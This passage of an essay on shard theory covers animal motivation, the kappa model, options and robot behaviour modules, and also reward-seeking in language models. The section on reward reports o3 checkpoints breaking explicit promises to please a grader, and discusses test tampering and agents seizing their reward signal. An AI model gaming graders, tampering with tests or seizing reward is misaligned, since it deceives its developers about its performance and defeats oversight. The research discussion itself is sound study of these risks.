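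Deliberate pursuit of salt seems to change less readily. In some experiments, rats short of salt for the first time did not work harder at actions that had produced it until they had tasted it again. In others, they immediately pressed a salt-related lever more. Mike Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue explains the difference, because the new appetite can act on it. If so, a rat could be strongly drawn to a cue for salt before it made better plans to obtain salt.

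### The kappa model

The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the animal's present bodily state as well as on what it has learned, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into equations. They begin with a standard formula for the learned value V of a situation:

V(s_t) = r_t + γV(s_{t+1})

Here s_t is the present situation, r_t is the reward the animal has learned to associate with it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The cue's present pull, which we can call W, also depends on a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's bodily state:

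W(s_t) = f(r_t, κ) + γV(s_{t+1})

The function f takes one of two forms:

multiplicative: f(r_t, κ) = κr_t

additive: f(r_t, κ) = r_t + log κ

If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1. Suppose the salt lever has a learned reward of −1.3 and nothing follows it. If salt shortage raises κ to 5, the multiplicative form gives 5 × −1.3 = −6.5, which makes the lever more repulsive. The additive form gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, so the lever becomes attractive without any change in the learned reward.

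Zhang and colleagues considered making κ negative in the multiplicative form, but this would also reverse the order of the animal's preferences. If three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the worst one the best. Adding 2.5 gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the order the same. They think addition is closer to what happens in real reversals.

Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt affects cues for salt much more than cues for water. In its multiplicative form, κ is a gate because it scales an influence according to context. The additive form is more than a gate because it can also change the direction of the influence.

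The model describes the reversal better than it explains it. Zhang and colleagues choose the additive form for cases where a value changes sign, so the equations don't predict which cases those will be. The brain also needs a way to select the cues that κ applies to. A cue for an equally unpleasant bitter taste might have the same learned reward of −1.3, but a shortage of salt shouldn't make that cue attractive. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted salt in particular, not just something unpleasant. This knowledge could be quite simple. The lever might activate some of the brain regions that respond to the taste of salt, without the rat planning anything.

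### How these influences compare with shards

| | Habit | Goal-directed action | Incentive salience | Shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A familiar situation | A goal in memory and a known way to reach it | A cue for a reward, or a vivid thought of it | Any input that reaches it, including thoughts |
| Target | None beyond the response | A particular outcome | The cue, the reward or both | A response for a reflex, an outcome for a planning shard |
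| Dependence on bodily state | Weak | Strong, but may require experience of the outcome in the new state | Strong and immediate | Possible if the state is part of the context |
| Need for a world model | None | Yes | At least a link from the cue to the outcome | None for a reflex, essential for planning |
| Speed of change | Slow, through further rewards or punishments | Immediate once the animal knows the outcome's new value | Immediate when the bodily state changes | Activation changes at once, learned connections more slowly |

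A shard's entries vary because the scale from reflexes to planning includes both habits and goal-directed actions. Incentive salience is harder to place on that scale because it can change as quickly as a plan and depends on what the cue predicts, but the rats gained nothing by nibbling the lever.

### Whether past reinforcement can explain the salt result

The rats had never received a reward for approaching the salt lever. If a shard pushes only toward behavior that past rewards have strengthened, the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted salt in their new condition. The result therefore contradicts a version of shard theory in which reinforcement explains every effect a cue has on behavior.

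A defender of shard theory could argue that the rats could have learned the link between the lever and salt without any reward, since the theory assumes that the brain learns most of its world model by prediction. An inborn circuit, like the one that makes sugar rewarding, could explain why the predicted taste of salt became attractive. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* supports this. It found that the activity of dopamine neurons in rats fell below normal at the taste of salt, but that the neurons responded strongly to it after sodium depletion. If the circuit also responds to a predicted taste, a shortage of salt would make the lever attractive at once.

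This answer is plausible, but it gives inborn circuits a larger role than Pope and Turner's account of juice does. In their account, the sugar circuit strengthens computations after the child has tasted juice. In the salt experiment, an inborn circuit would have to evaluate a prediction while the rat was deciding what to do. Byrnes's account of inborn reactions with learned triggers already allows for this.

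The defender could add that the rats had learned to approach a lever that predicted a good taste. Mike Robinson and Berridge accept that training with the sugar lever may have helped the salt lever become attractive. But the rats kept ignoring the lever that predicted nothing, so a general habit of approaching levers can't explain the result. To apply what they had learned to the salt lever, the rats still needed some way to treat the predicted salt as good.

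Another possible answer is that bodily state is part of a shard's context. This works for thirst, because a child has drunk juice both when thirsty and when not, and can learn the difference. It works less well for a condition the animal has never experienced. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* presents a learning model in which bodily need affects choices, and discusses the salt case. However, the model uses a utility function to relate need to value, so the animal does not have to learn that relation from rewards.

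Like the disgust reaction, the new attraction fits Udell's definition of a shard but not Pope and Turner's, because every reinforcement event involving the salt lever had taught the rats to avoid it. Pope and Turner could classify the attraction as an evolved drive with a learned trigger, but shard theory would then leave out some of the strongest cravings that learned cues produce.

### Testing the juice-shard and an artificial agent

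The devaluation test could separate the parts of a juice-shard. Making a child ill to devalue juice would be wrong, but letting the child drink until full would also make juice less valuable. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice could drink for 45 minutes before a test. On one day they drank the flavor they had earned by pressing a lever, and on another day a different flavor. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had earned. They had drunk similar amounts on both days, so general fullness can't explain the difference.

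An experimenter could similarly let a child drink her fill of juice on one day and milk on another, then each time show her a sealed juice pouch and give her a chance to go to the kitchen. If she reached for the pouch equally often on both days but went to the kitchen less after drinking juice, the reaching would be a habit and the trip would be goal-directed. To test for a craving, the experimenter could play a sound she associated with juice while she did a task that earned it. If she worked harder even when full of juice, the sound would be driving her regardless of how much she was likely to enjoy the juice.

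To test an artificial agent, researchers could train a network to collect juice in one room and water in another, saving copies at several stages of training. They would then have to convey to the network that juice had become worthless, without retraining it in the juice room. An agent with memory could learn this elsewhere, and a language model could receive it in a message. A simple policy network without memory could learn it only through a change in its weights, which might also directly alter its behavior in the juice room.

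The researchers would then freeze the weights, return the agent to the juice room and hide the results of its actions. A goal-directed agent should collect less juice than a copy that had learned that water was worthless. If it collected just as much, the researchers would need to check that it had learned that juice was worthless, for example by offering it a direct choice between juice and water. Comparing the saved copies would show whether further training made the network less sensitive to devaluation, as it did in Adams's rats. Unlike with a rat, the researchers could repeat the test thousands of times from the same starting point.

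They could also imitate the salt experiment. During training, one object would predict a penalty, and an input for bodily need would always be zero. At test, they would switch on that input to indicate that the agent now needed whatever had caused the penalty. REINFORCE would have left the weights from the input unchanged because it was inactive throughout training. The network's response would therefore depend on its random starting weights, and training would not have taught it to approach the object when the input was on. To reproduce the rats' behavior reliably, its designers would have to build in a connection between the need and the object's value. A language model might succeed without that built-in connection if a message explained what the new signal meant.

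## What a shard steers toward: concepts in the agent's world model

Tests such as devaluation can show that a child goes to the kitchen to get some outcome, but they leave some doubt about which one. Whenever she drank juice, she also tasted something sweet and her reward circuit became active. She could have learned to seek the juice, the sweetness or the activity of the circuit. Shard theorists mostly expect that she learned to seek the juice. They claim a sophisticated shard usually pushes toward things as the agent's world model represents them, such as juice, friends or a tidy room, though some shards may push toward particular sensations.

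### Why juice and not reward

The argument starts from credit assignment. If the child goes to the kitchen because she thinks there is juice in the refrigerator, the reward that follows strengthens the computations that led to the trip, which used her concept of juice. The next time she chooses a plan, the prediction of juice counts for more. She knows nothing about reward circuits, so her decision involved no thought about reward that credit assignment could strengthen.

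In a simple network, the logit of a plan might be:

z = w_J × J + w_R × R

J is 1 if the world model predicts that the plan leads to juice, and R is 1 if it predicts that the plan leads to activity in the reward circuit. Otherwise they are 0. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the only alternative is to stay put, which has a logit of 0. The child then goes to the kitchen half the time. With a learning rate and reward of 1, one rewarded trip raises w_J to 0.5 and the probability of going to 62 percent. Because she can't yet predict what her reward circuit will do, R is 0 and w_R doesn't change.

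### Resistance to wireheading

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward circuit directly or, in an artificial agent, taking control of the reward signal. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a bin. Suppose the robot works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing the button doesn't put trash in the bin, so the shards that earlier rewards created wouldn't bid for it. Similarly, a plan that gave the child reward without juice would have a logit of 0, however large w_J had become.

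This would make an agent indifferent to wireheading. Turner adds that the agent might also resist it. A robot with enough foresight could predict that pressing the button would reinforce pressing and eventually lead it to neglect the trash. Its trash-related shards would then bid against pressing the button. Turner and Udell both explain why people avoid addictive drugs this way.

An agent without that foresight could still find the reward by accident. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their brains through electrodes. The rats didn't need a concept of reward, since the stimulation reinforced whatever they had just done. Turner accepts that a robot that hit its button while exploring would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the consequences.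 He also thinks people care about pleasure to some extent. He guesses that most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure.

De Font Reaulx explains resistance to wireheading differently, proposing that the mind treats a reward signal as evidence of how valuable something is, much as it treats light reaching the retina as evidence of how far away an object is. A manufactured reward would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, so an agent that understands this has no reason to seek it.

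*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches the opposite conclusion about an idealized agent that must learn its goal from observation. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward pleased them. No observation could refute this, so the agent would have a reason to take control of the reward. This is a problem for de Font Reaulx's account unless something besides experience, such as natural selection, makes the agent treat reward as evidence of something else. It is less of a problem for shard theory, in which reward changes an agent's weights whether or not the agent has any theory of what reward means.

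### When the agent already represents reward

The argument depends on R being 0 during training. If the child could predict both the juice and the activity of her reward circuit, one rewarded trip would raise both weights to 0.5. She would then be equally likely to choose juice alone or reward alone.

Language models may be in this position. Turner once argued that reward-seeking would have to start early in reinforcement learning, before an agent knew about reward. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws this argument because language models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that reinforcement learning alone won't produce a model that mainly pursues reward for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude toward altering its own reward function, and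 Claude almost never did so.

More recent evidence is less favorable to Turner's view. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets left out how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate that behavior. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

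The models were saved copies from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks.

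The model represents the grader, so this result fits the claim that learned influences attach to concepts. But the concept is close to reward, which Turner's argument was meant to exclude. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it for some further purpose. They also expect reward-seeking to depend on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. A shard for pleasing graders would behave this way.

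Pleasing a grader is also different from wanting the reward signal itself. One commenter on Turner's reassessment suggests asking which step in a causal chain an agent is motivated to bring about. In a coding task, the model writes code, the code passes tests, the grader approves, the computer records a number, and the weights change. Another commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task", in a sense that can include tampering with the tests, but doubts that it would overwrite the recorded number. A third finds it plausible that models will come to care about the number, much as people get addicted to drugs.

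### When another concept fits the same rewards

A learner that knows nothing about reward can still learn to steer toward the wrong thing. If juice always comes in a red pouch, the concepts of juice and of a red pouch are both active in every rewarded decision, and credit assignment strengthens both. If the unit for red pouches is twice as active as the one for juice, its weight grows twice as much, and its contribution to the logit grows four times as much. The argument from credit assignment therefore rules out concepts that played no part in the decision, but it doesn't identify the right one among those that did. For example, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

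Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argues that broad training will remove such imperfect stand-ins for reward. If the designers move the coin around, running to the right no longer works. As an agent trains on more kinds of tasks, fewer features correlate with reward across all of them. Solving mazes and writing sonnets may have little in common except that success brings reward. Training should then favor agents that pursue a representation of reward itself. Chan considers reward maximization a useful but incomplete first approximation of what trained agents do.

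Turner replies that training changes the existing agent in response to what that agent has done, rather than choosing the best of all possible agents. A highly rewarded trick therefore has no effect if the agent never tries it. He adds that natural selection favored fitness without producing animals that wanted it. But he accepts that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while strengthening each task-specific computation only on its own task.

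Shard theory suggests another reply to Chan's objection. A maze-shard and a sonnet-shard, each active in its own context, could together match the reward on every training task, though neither would do so alone. On an unfamiliar task, an agent that cared about reward could try to work out what the grader wanted, while an agent with only these two shards might have no relevant one. The objection is therefore strongest when training keeps adding new kinds of tasks.

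The trend in o3 gives the objection some support. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage models to attend to the grader, because this strategy works in many environments. They also doubt that broader training would remove it, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score as well as one that does what its developers intend. So broad training can expose an agent that runs to the right instead of collecting the coin, but it may not expose one that collects the coin in order to score well with the grader.

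### Three meanings of grounding

When people describe a shard as grounded in a concept, they may mean only that the shard takes the concept as an input. The baby's juice-shard becomes active when her representation of juice does, just as a maze-solving network may respond to internal channels that track a piece of cheese. Knowing the input doesn't tell us what the shard steers toward, because a child who hates juice also needs the concept of juice to push the juice away.

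A shard can also use the concept by favoring a plan because the world model predicts that it will end with juice. Suppose someone tells the child that the pouch in front of her is empty and that there is a full one upstairs. She will still reach for the pouch if her shard responds only to the sight of it, but she will go upstairs if her shard responds to predictions about juice. Saying that a shard cares about juice must mean at least that it responds to such predictions, whether shards share one world model or each have their own.

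In the most demanding sense, the shard keeps tracking the same thing when the concept changes. The child may learn that some of the drinks she called juice are flavored sugar water. Her shard might then favor real juice, all the sweet drinks, or whatever still comes in a pouch. In a network, further training might make the units that represented juice also respond to lemonade. A shard connected to those units would start to favor lemonade, and later rewards wouldn't correct this, because lemonade is sweet too. The argument from credit assignment explains how a shard becomes connected to a concept, but gives no reason to expect the shard to keep tracking the same thing.

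### Predictions and plans in a Sokoban network

A shard can favor plans for their predicted outcomes only if the agent has a world model that makes predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including models of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators. Some use it for a representation of the present state alone. An agent with only that kind of model could represent where the juice is but could not predict what would happen if it walked there.

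Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for predictions inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in world model and was trained by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. It has an internal memory that is laid out like the board, and it updates this memory three times before each move.

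Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. To check, they trained probes, which are simple models that predict a given fact from a network's internal activations. Probes that received only the network's activations for one square predicted both directions far better than similar probes that received the board itself. The network had therefore computed a good deal about its own future moves.

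Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out not to work. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate.

They then tested whether the network used these routes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations so that the network would represent the short route as one it would never take and the first step of the long route as one it would take. They did this in 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route, at each of the network's three layers. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network solved the level by the long route, both after these changes and after random changes of similar size.

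| Changed route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random change | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that predictions about future moves influence what the network does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how a Sokoban network of the same family represents its future moves and how its filters build up a plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

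The experiments don't show why the network pushes boxes onto targets. During training, pushing boxes onto targets also completed levels and earned reward. A network that steered toward any one of these three outcomes would need much the same routes, so finding the routes doesn't show which one it steers toward.

### A proof that general agents have world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned to predict its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

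Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The agent chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

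|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a stiff refrigerator door opens on 80 percent of tries, and δ is 0.1. The estimate is within 0.19 of the true probability if the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, and within 0.06 if it can handle goals with 101.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. The first wins if the door opens at most k times in 100 tries, and the second wins if it opens more than k times. The agent's first action shows which bet it has chosen. If the door opens about 80% of the time, a competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" at around k = 80. The switching point therefore shows roughly what probability of the door opening is implicit in the agent's policy.

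Richens and colleagues also prove that this doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices don't usefully limit the probabilities. So a baby with only a reaching reflex needn't have a predictive world model.

The original theorem doesn't cover agents that choose partly at random, as an agent does when its shards only raise or lower the probabilities of actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also shows that it is enough for the agent to handle goals that offer a choice between two sequences of subgoals, instead of every goal up to a given length.

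These results concern what an agent can do when given a goal. The environment in the theorem has no reward function, so the theorem doesn't show which goals the agent would adopt through training. It does show that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, but the network might still have no separate representation of juice for a shard to use.

Richens and colleagues' method recovers a world model from an agent's policy and goals. They compare it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Finding out what a shard steers toward is closer to inverse reinforcement learning. It requires situations where the possible goals lead to different choices, such as an offer of juice without reward or reward without juice.

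## How shards differ from options, skills and behavior modules

Engineers were building agents out of reusable pieces of behavior long before Pope and Turner wrote about shards. For a child who wants juice, such pieces include walking to the kitchen, opening the refrigerator and reaching for the pouch. One reader of the September essay complained that almost none of its true claims were original and that its new vocabulary made older research harder to find. The reader was mainly thinking of theories of the brain as a predictor, but robotics and reinforcement learning contain closer precedents.

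### Options

In reinforcement learning, the usual name for a reusable piece of behavior is an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it by three parts:

option = (I, π, β)

The start set I contains the situations in which the agent may begin the option. The sub-policy π gives the probability of each action while the option is running. The stopping rule β gives the probability of stopping in each situation. For example, an option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door. Following its sub-policy, the agent would reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would stop once the door was open. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

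Their main example is a grid divided into four rooms, with a gap in each wall between neighboring rooms. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, and a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time. Each room has two options, one for each way out. The option for leaving by the east gap can start anywhere in the room, follows the shortest path to the gap, and stops on arrival.

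These options make planning faster. Suppose the goal is one of the gaps, and the agent works out how good each cell is in rounds, looking one choice ahead each time. With single moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round. With the eight options, they spread by one room per round, so every cell has an accurate value after two rounds. If the goal is in the middle of a room, the agent also needs single moves, because the options alone never reach it.

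A policy over options, separate from the options themselves, determines when the agent uses each one. It gives each available option a probability in each situation. In the child's case, the option is the ability to get to the kitchen, and the policy over options makes her more likely to go there when she is thirsty. A juice-shard that bids for the trip therefore corresponds to part of the policy over options, not to an option.

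Only one option normally runs at a time, though the agent can drop it early. Sutton and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well if it interrupts an option whenever choosing again looks better than continuing. In one test, an agent crossed an open space using seven options, each leading to a different landmark. It took 600 steps when it had to finish each option it started and 474 when it could switch early. The best possible route took 425.

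### Where skills come from

The four-room agent had hand-written options, but an agent can also learn its options. Sutton and colleagues gave one exit from a room a value of 1 and everywhere else outside the room a value of 0, then did the same for each of the eight exits. An agent that moved at random learned how to reach all eight, although the environment had no goal and gave no reward.

The value of 1 acts as a reward for one option only. Like the sugar reward in the juice example, it shapes a behavior without having to appear in the finished sub-policy. However, a person chose the exits as subgoals, and the paper leaves open where subgoals should come from in general.

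Work on skill discovery tries to fill this gap, where "skill" is a looser word for a learned option. Some methods pick out places that an agent often passes through when it succeeds but not when it fails. Others look for places that connect two otherwise separate regions, such as doorways, which an agent could find from the layout of the rooms alone. The skill of reaching a doorway would be useful for many purposes, but the agent would have no particular inclination to stand in doorways.

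The option-critic approach learns the sub-policies and stopping rules directly from the reward for the whole task. Nobody specifies the subgoals, which is closer to how shards are supposed to form. In practice it tends to fail, often because the options degenerate. For example, one option may end up handling the whole task, or every option may stop after a single step. This is a warning for shard theory, because it shows that training on reward doesn't reliably divide behavior into useful parts, even when the design has places for them.

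### Robots made of behaviors

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a control system divided into layers that each produce a complete behavior. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it toward distant places. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture. It addressed a weakness in typical robots of the time, which sensed their surroundings, built a map, made a plan and then carried it out, so a fault at any stage could stop the whole machine.

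Each layer consists of simple modules that send one another messages. A higher layer can block a message in a lower one and substitute its own, but the lower layer keeps running. With only the lowest layer, the robot sat in an open space until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors. With the second layer added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. The third layer steered it toward a distant point, and when someone walked in front of it, the robot made a detour and then carried on.

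Brooks's layered design has much in common with shard theory. He expected a robot to have several goals whose importance depended on context, such as inspecting a railroad track and getting off it when a train is coming. He also used no central controller. But his layers have no shared memory, whereas Pope and Turner think a child's shards mostly use one world model. Brooks also never altered a layer once it worked, but in a learner, later rewards can change the early reflexes that newer behavior depends on.

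In Arkin's (1989) *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, several behaviors steer a robot at once. Each active behavior, called a motor schema, produces a vector (a direction and a speed), and the robot follows the sum of the vectors. One schema pulls the robot toward its goal, another keeps it on the path, and the robot creates a new schema for every obstacle it detects. The push away from an obstacle grows as the robot gets closer and as it becomes more certain that the obstacle is real. The idea came partly from a model of how frogs get around a fence to reach a worm.

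Adding arrows can leave a robot stuck, because the pushes and pulls can cancel out when an obstacle blocks the whole sidewalk. Arkin therefore made the path-following schema weaken when the robot has stopped, so the robot can leave the sidewalk. The schema regains its strength once the robot has passed the obstacle. In a hallway the schema never weakens, because a robot that left the path would hit the wall.

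In a third design, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN; Rosenblatt, 1997), modules vote on each possible command, so that a robot can pursue several goals "without the need to average commands". Each module gives every steering angle a vote between −1 and +1. A central arbiter multiplies each vote by its module's weight, adds up the results for each angle and picks the angle with the highest total.

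Suppose a robot is heading for a tree. One module favors a beacon to the left of the tree, another favors a beacon to the right, and a third votes against collisions. If all three have equal weight, the votes might be:

| Module | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left beacon | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right beacon | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Avoid obstacles | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

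The robot turns left. If it had added arrows instead, the pulls to the left and right would have canceled out, and it would have slowed to a stop in front of the tree.

Of the three designs, voting is the most like shard theory. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* describes modules that vote for actions that satisfy their objectives and against those that don't, which is very close to what Pope and Turner mean by bids. The weights on the votes can also change during a mission, so they work as gates. In a 1990s robot, the modules already ranged from reflexes to planning. One used a neural network that had learned to follow roads from camera images, and another planned routes on a map and voted for the steering angles that fitted them.

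### Choosing one behavior or blending several

In the lecture slides *Command and Behavior Fusion*, Kaminka distinguishes behavior selection, in which one module takes control, from behavior fusion, in which several modules contribute to one command. Options and subsumption layers mostly use selection, while motor schemas and votes use fusion. The division isn't strict, since one module in Brooks's robot adds up the pushes from nearby obstacles and the pull of the intended direction.

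The difference matters when one action could serve two purposes. Suppose the child can stay home and drink juice, visit her grandmother, who has only milk, or visit her aunt, who has juice. If her strongest shard took control, she would stay home for the juice or visit her grandmother for the company. If both shards bid on all three plans, visiting her aunt could win even if it is neither shard's first choice. Pope and Turner describe bids that combine in this way, though the child still carries out only one plan.

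Another reader of their essay compared shards with the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish, as Stephan Guyenet describes it in *The Hungry Brain*. In Guyenet's account, each small region of the lamprey's pallium, the structure that evolved into the cortex in other animals, is responsible for one behavior, such as tracking prey, attaching to a rock or fleeing. Each region sends a bid to the striatum, part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia. The bid's strength depends on the lamprey's surroundings and internal state, so the bid for fleeing is very strong when a predator is near. The basal ganglia block all the behaviors by default and release only the one with the strongest bid.

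The reader thought this made shard theory more likely to be right. The account supports the idea that context-dependent bids can control an animal. But the lamprey selects one behavior, because it can't mate and flee at the same time, and its bids are for ways of acting, while shards can also bid for predicted outcomes. The account also doesn't trace the lamprey's behaviors to past rewards. Fleeing and mating are more likely to be evolved drives, which Pope and Turner's definition excludes.

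### What the word "shard" adds

The table compares these units with shards as Pope and Turner describe them.

| Unit | Origin | Control | Boundaries | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | Designed, or learned for a subgoal | One at a time | Explicit | A way of acting |
| Subsumption layer | Designed | All run, but higher layers can override lower ones | Explicit | A way of acting |
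| Motor schema | Designed | Simultaneous | Explicit | A direction and speed |
| Voting module | Mostly designed, sometimes trained | Simultaneous | Explicit | Votes on commands, sometimes based on a goal |
| Lamprey brain region | Probably evolved | One at a time | Anatomical | A way of acting |
| Shard | Emerges from reinforcement | Simultaneous | Implicit | A response for a reflex, an outcome for a planning shard |

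Almost every property of a shard appears somewhere else in the table. Engineers already had units that context activates, that act together, that improve with reward and that pursue goals. Shard theory adds the claim that ordinary training produces such units even when nobody has designed the system to include them. The term "shard" is therefore more a part of a hypothesis about what learning produces than a name for a new mechanism.

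The shard hypothesis is harder to test than a claim about behavior modules. Anyone can list the modules of a voting robot by reading its program, turn one off and see what changes. A shard has no label and may share circuits with others, so a researcher has to find it before testing it. Brooks noted the related risk that complicated behavior may reflect a complicated environment, and that an observer may be reading the complexity into it. His robot's detour around a person could look like persistence, though it came from a few simple modules, each running as usual.

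### One skill, several shards

A shard is easiest to distinguish from a skill when the two don't match up one to one. Walking to the kitchen serves the child's juice-shard, but also a shard for pleasing adults when her father asks her to fetch a spoon. Her juice-shard can also use several skills, such as walking, opening the refrigerator and asking someone taller for help.

She can therefore lose either the skill or the motivation without losing the other. If she sprains her ankle, she can't walk to the kitchen, but she still wants juice and may ask someone to bring it. If she has just drunk her fill, she stops going to the kitchen for juice, but she can still walk there for a spoon.

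Pope and Turner's short definition doesn't separate shards from skills. Juice strengthened the computations that carry the child to the kitchen, so on a broad reading they belong to her juice-shard. But praise for fetching the spoon strengthened them too, so they also belong to the other shard. The narrower reading of "influence" that keeps ordinary perception out of a shard also keeps these computations out, leaving them as a skill that any shard can use.

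The distinction between skills and shards disappears in the simplest cases. When the baby reaches for a pouch because she sees it, one circuit both prompts and produces the movement, so there is no separate motivation to remove. Skills and shards become distinct only once the agent can choose the same behavior for different reasons.

### Skills that emerge in a trained network

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can develop something like options without a designer specifying them. The team, at Google, trained networks on recordings of agents moving through a maze-like space. The networks had to predict each agent's next action, much as language models predict the next word. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for what an agent was trying to do.

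One version used a 7-by-7 grid with eight colored cells and four walls, placed at random in each episode. The agents had to visit colors in a specific order, and visiting a wrong color ended the attempt. The orders were built from four fixed pairs of colors, so each pair was a subgoal. In the other version, a simulated four-legged robot had to solve a similar problem by controlling its eight joints.

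The researchers first trained probes to read the current subgoal from the grid network's activations. The probes became more accurate later in an episode, when the network had more of the agent's behavior as input. So the network had learned to infer where an agent was heading, although it was trained only to predict the next step.

They then tested whether they could use these representations to control behavior. For each subgoal, they trained a small controller that changes the activations partway through the network:

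e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of activations at one point in the network, and U is a table of numbers for one subgoal. When the researchers switched on the controllers in the right order, the network usually completed sequences that were longer than any in its training and that combined the subgoals in new orders. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual movements.

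So far the researchers had supplied the subgoals. They next added a second network, called a metacontroller, that had to discover them. It produces a short code z, which determines the controller, and a switching value β between 0 and 1:

new z = β × proposed z + (1 − β) × old z

When β is near 0, the metacontroller keeps the same controller running, and when β is near 1, it switches to another. At a β of 0.02, 98 percent of the new code is carried over from the old one. During this stage the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including what the agent did later, and it was trained to improve the predictions of the agent's actions. β settled close to 0 or 1 even though the training didn't push it toward those values, and it jumped to 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoals. Each controller then resembled an option, with a sub-policy such as "go to blue" and a learned stopping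 rule.

This worked only if the predictive network stayed frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again, a degenerate result like those of the option-critic. The comparison is good evidence that the metacontroller found subgoals that the predictive network already represented.

Finally, the researchers used reward to train on new tasks. The grid task was a sequence of 12 colors, twice as long as those in the recordings, with a single reward for completing all of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network's individual actions, which at the start had about a one-in-a-million chance of success, so it had almost nothing to reinforce. Kobayashi and colleagues instead used a method they call internal RL, in which a new policy chose among the codes and left each controller running until the next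 switch. This policy reached a high success rate on both versions. None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million attempts, including one that had to choose a new code at every step.

The results come from small, orderly tasks built out of subgoals, and the authors urge caution about how far the advantage will carry over. "Emergent" also describes the representations better than the controllers, which needed a purpose-built metacontroller. On its own, the predictive network reproduced sequences like those in its recordings and did not try new combinations of subgoals.

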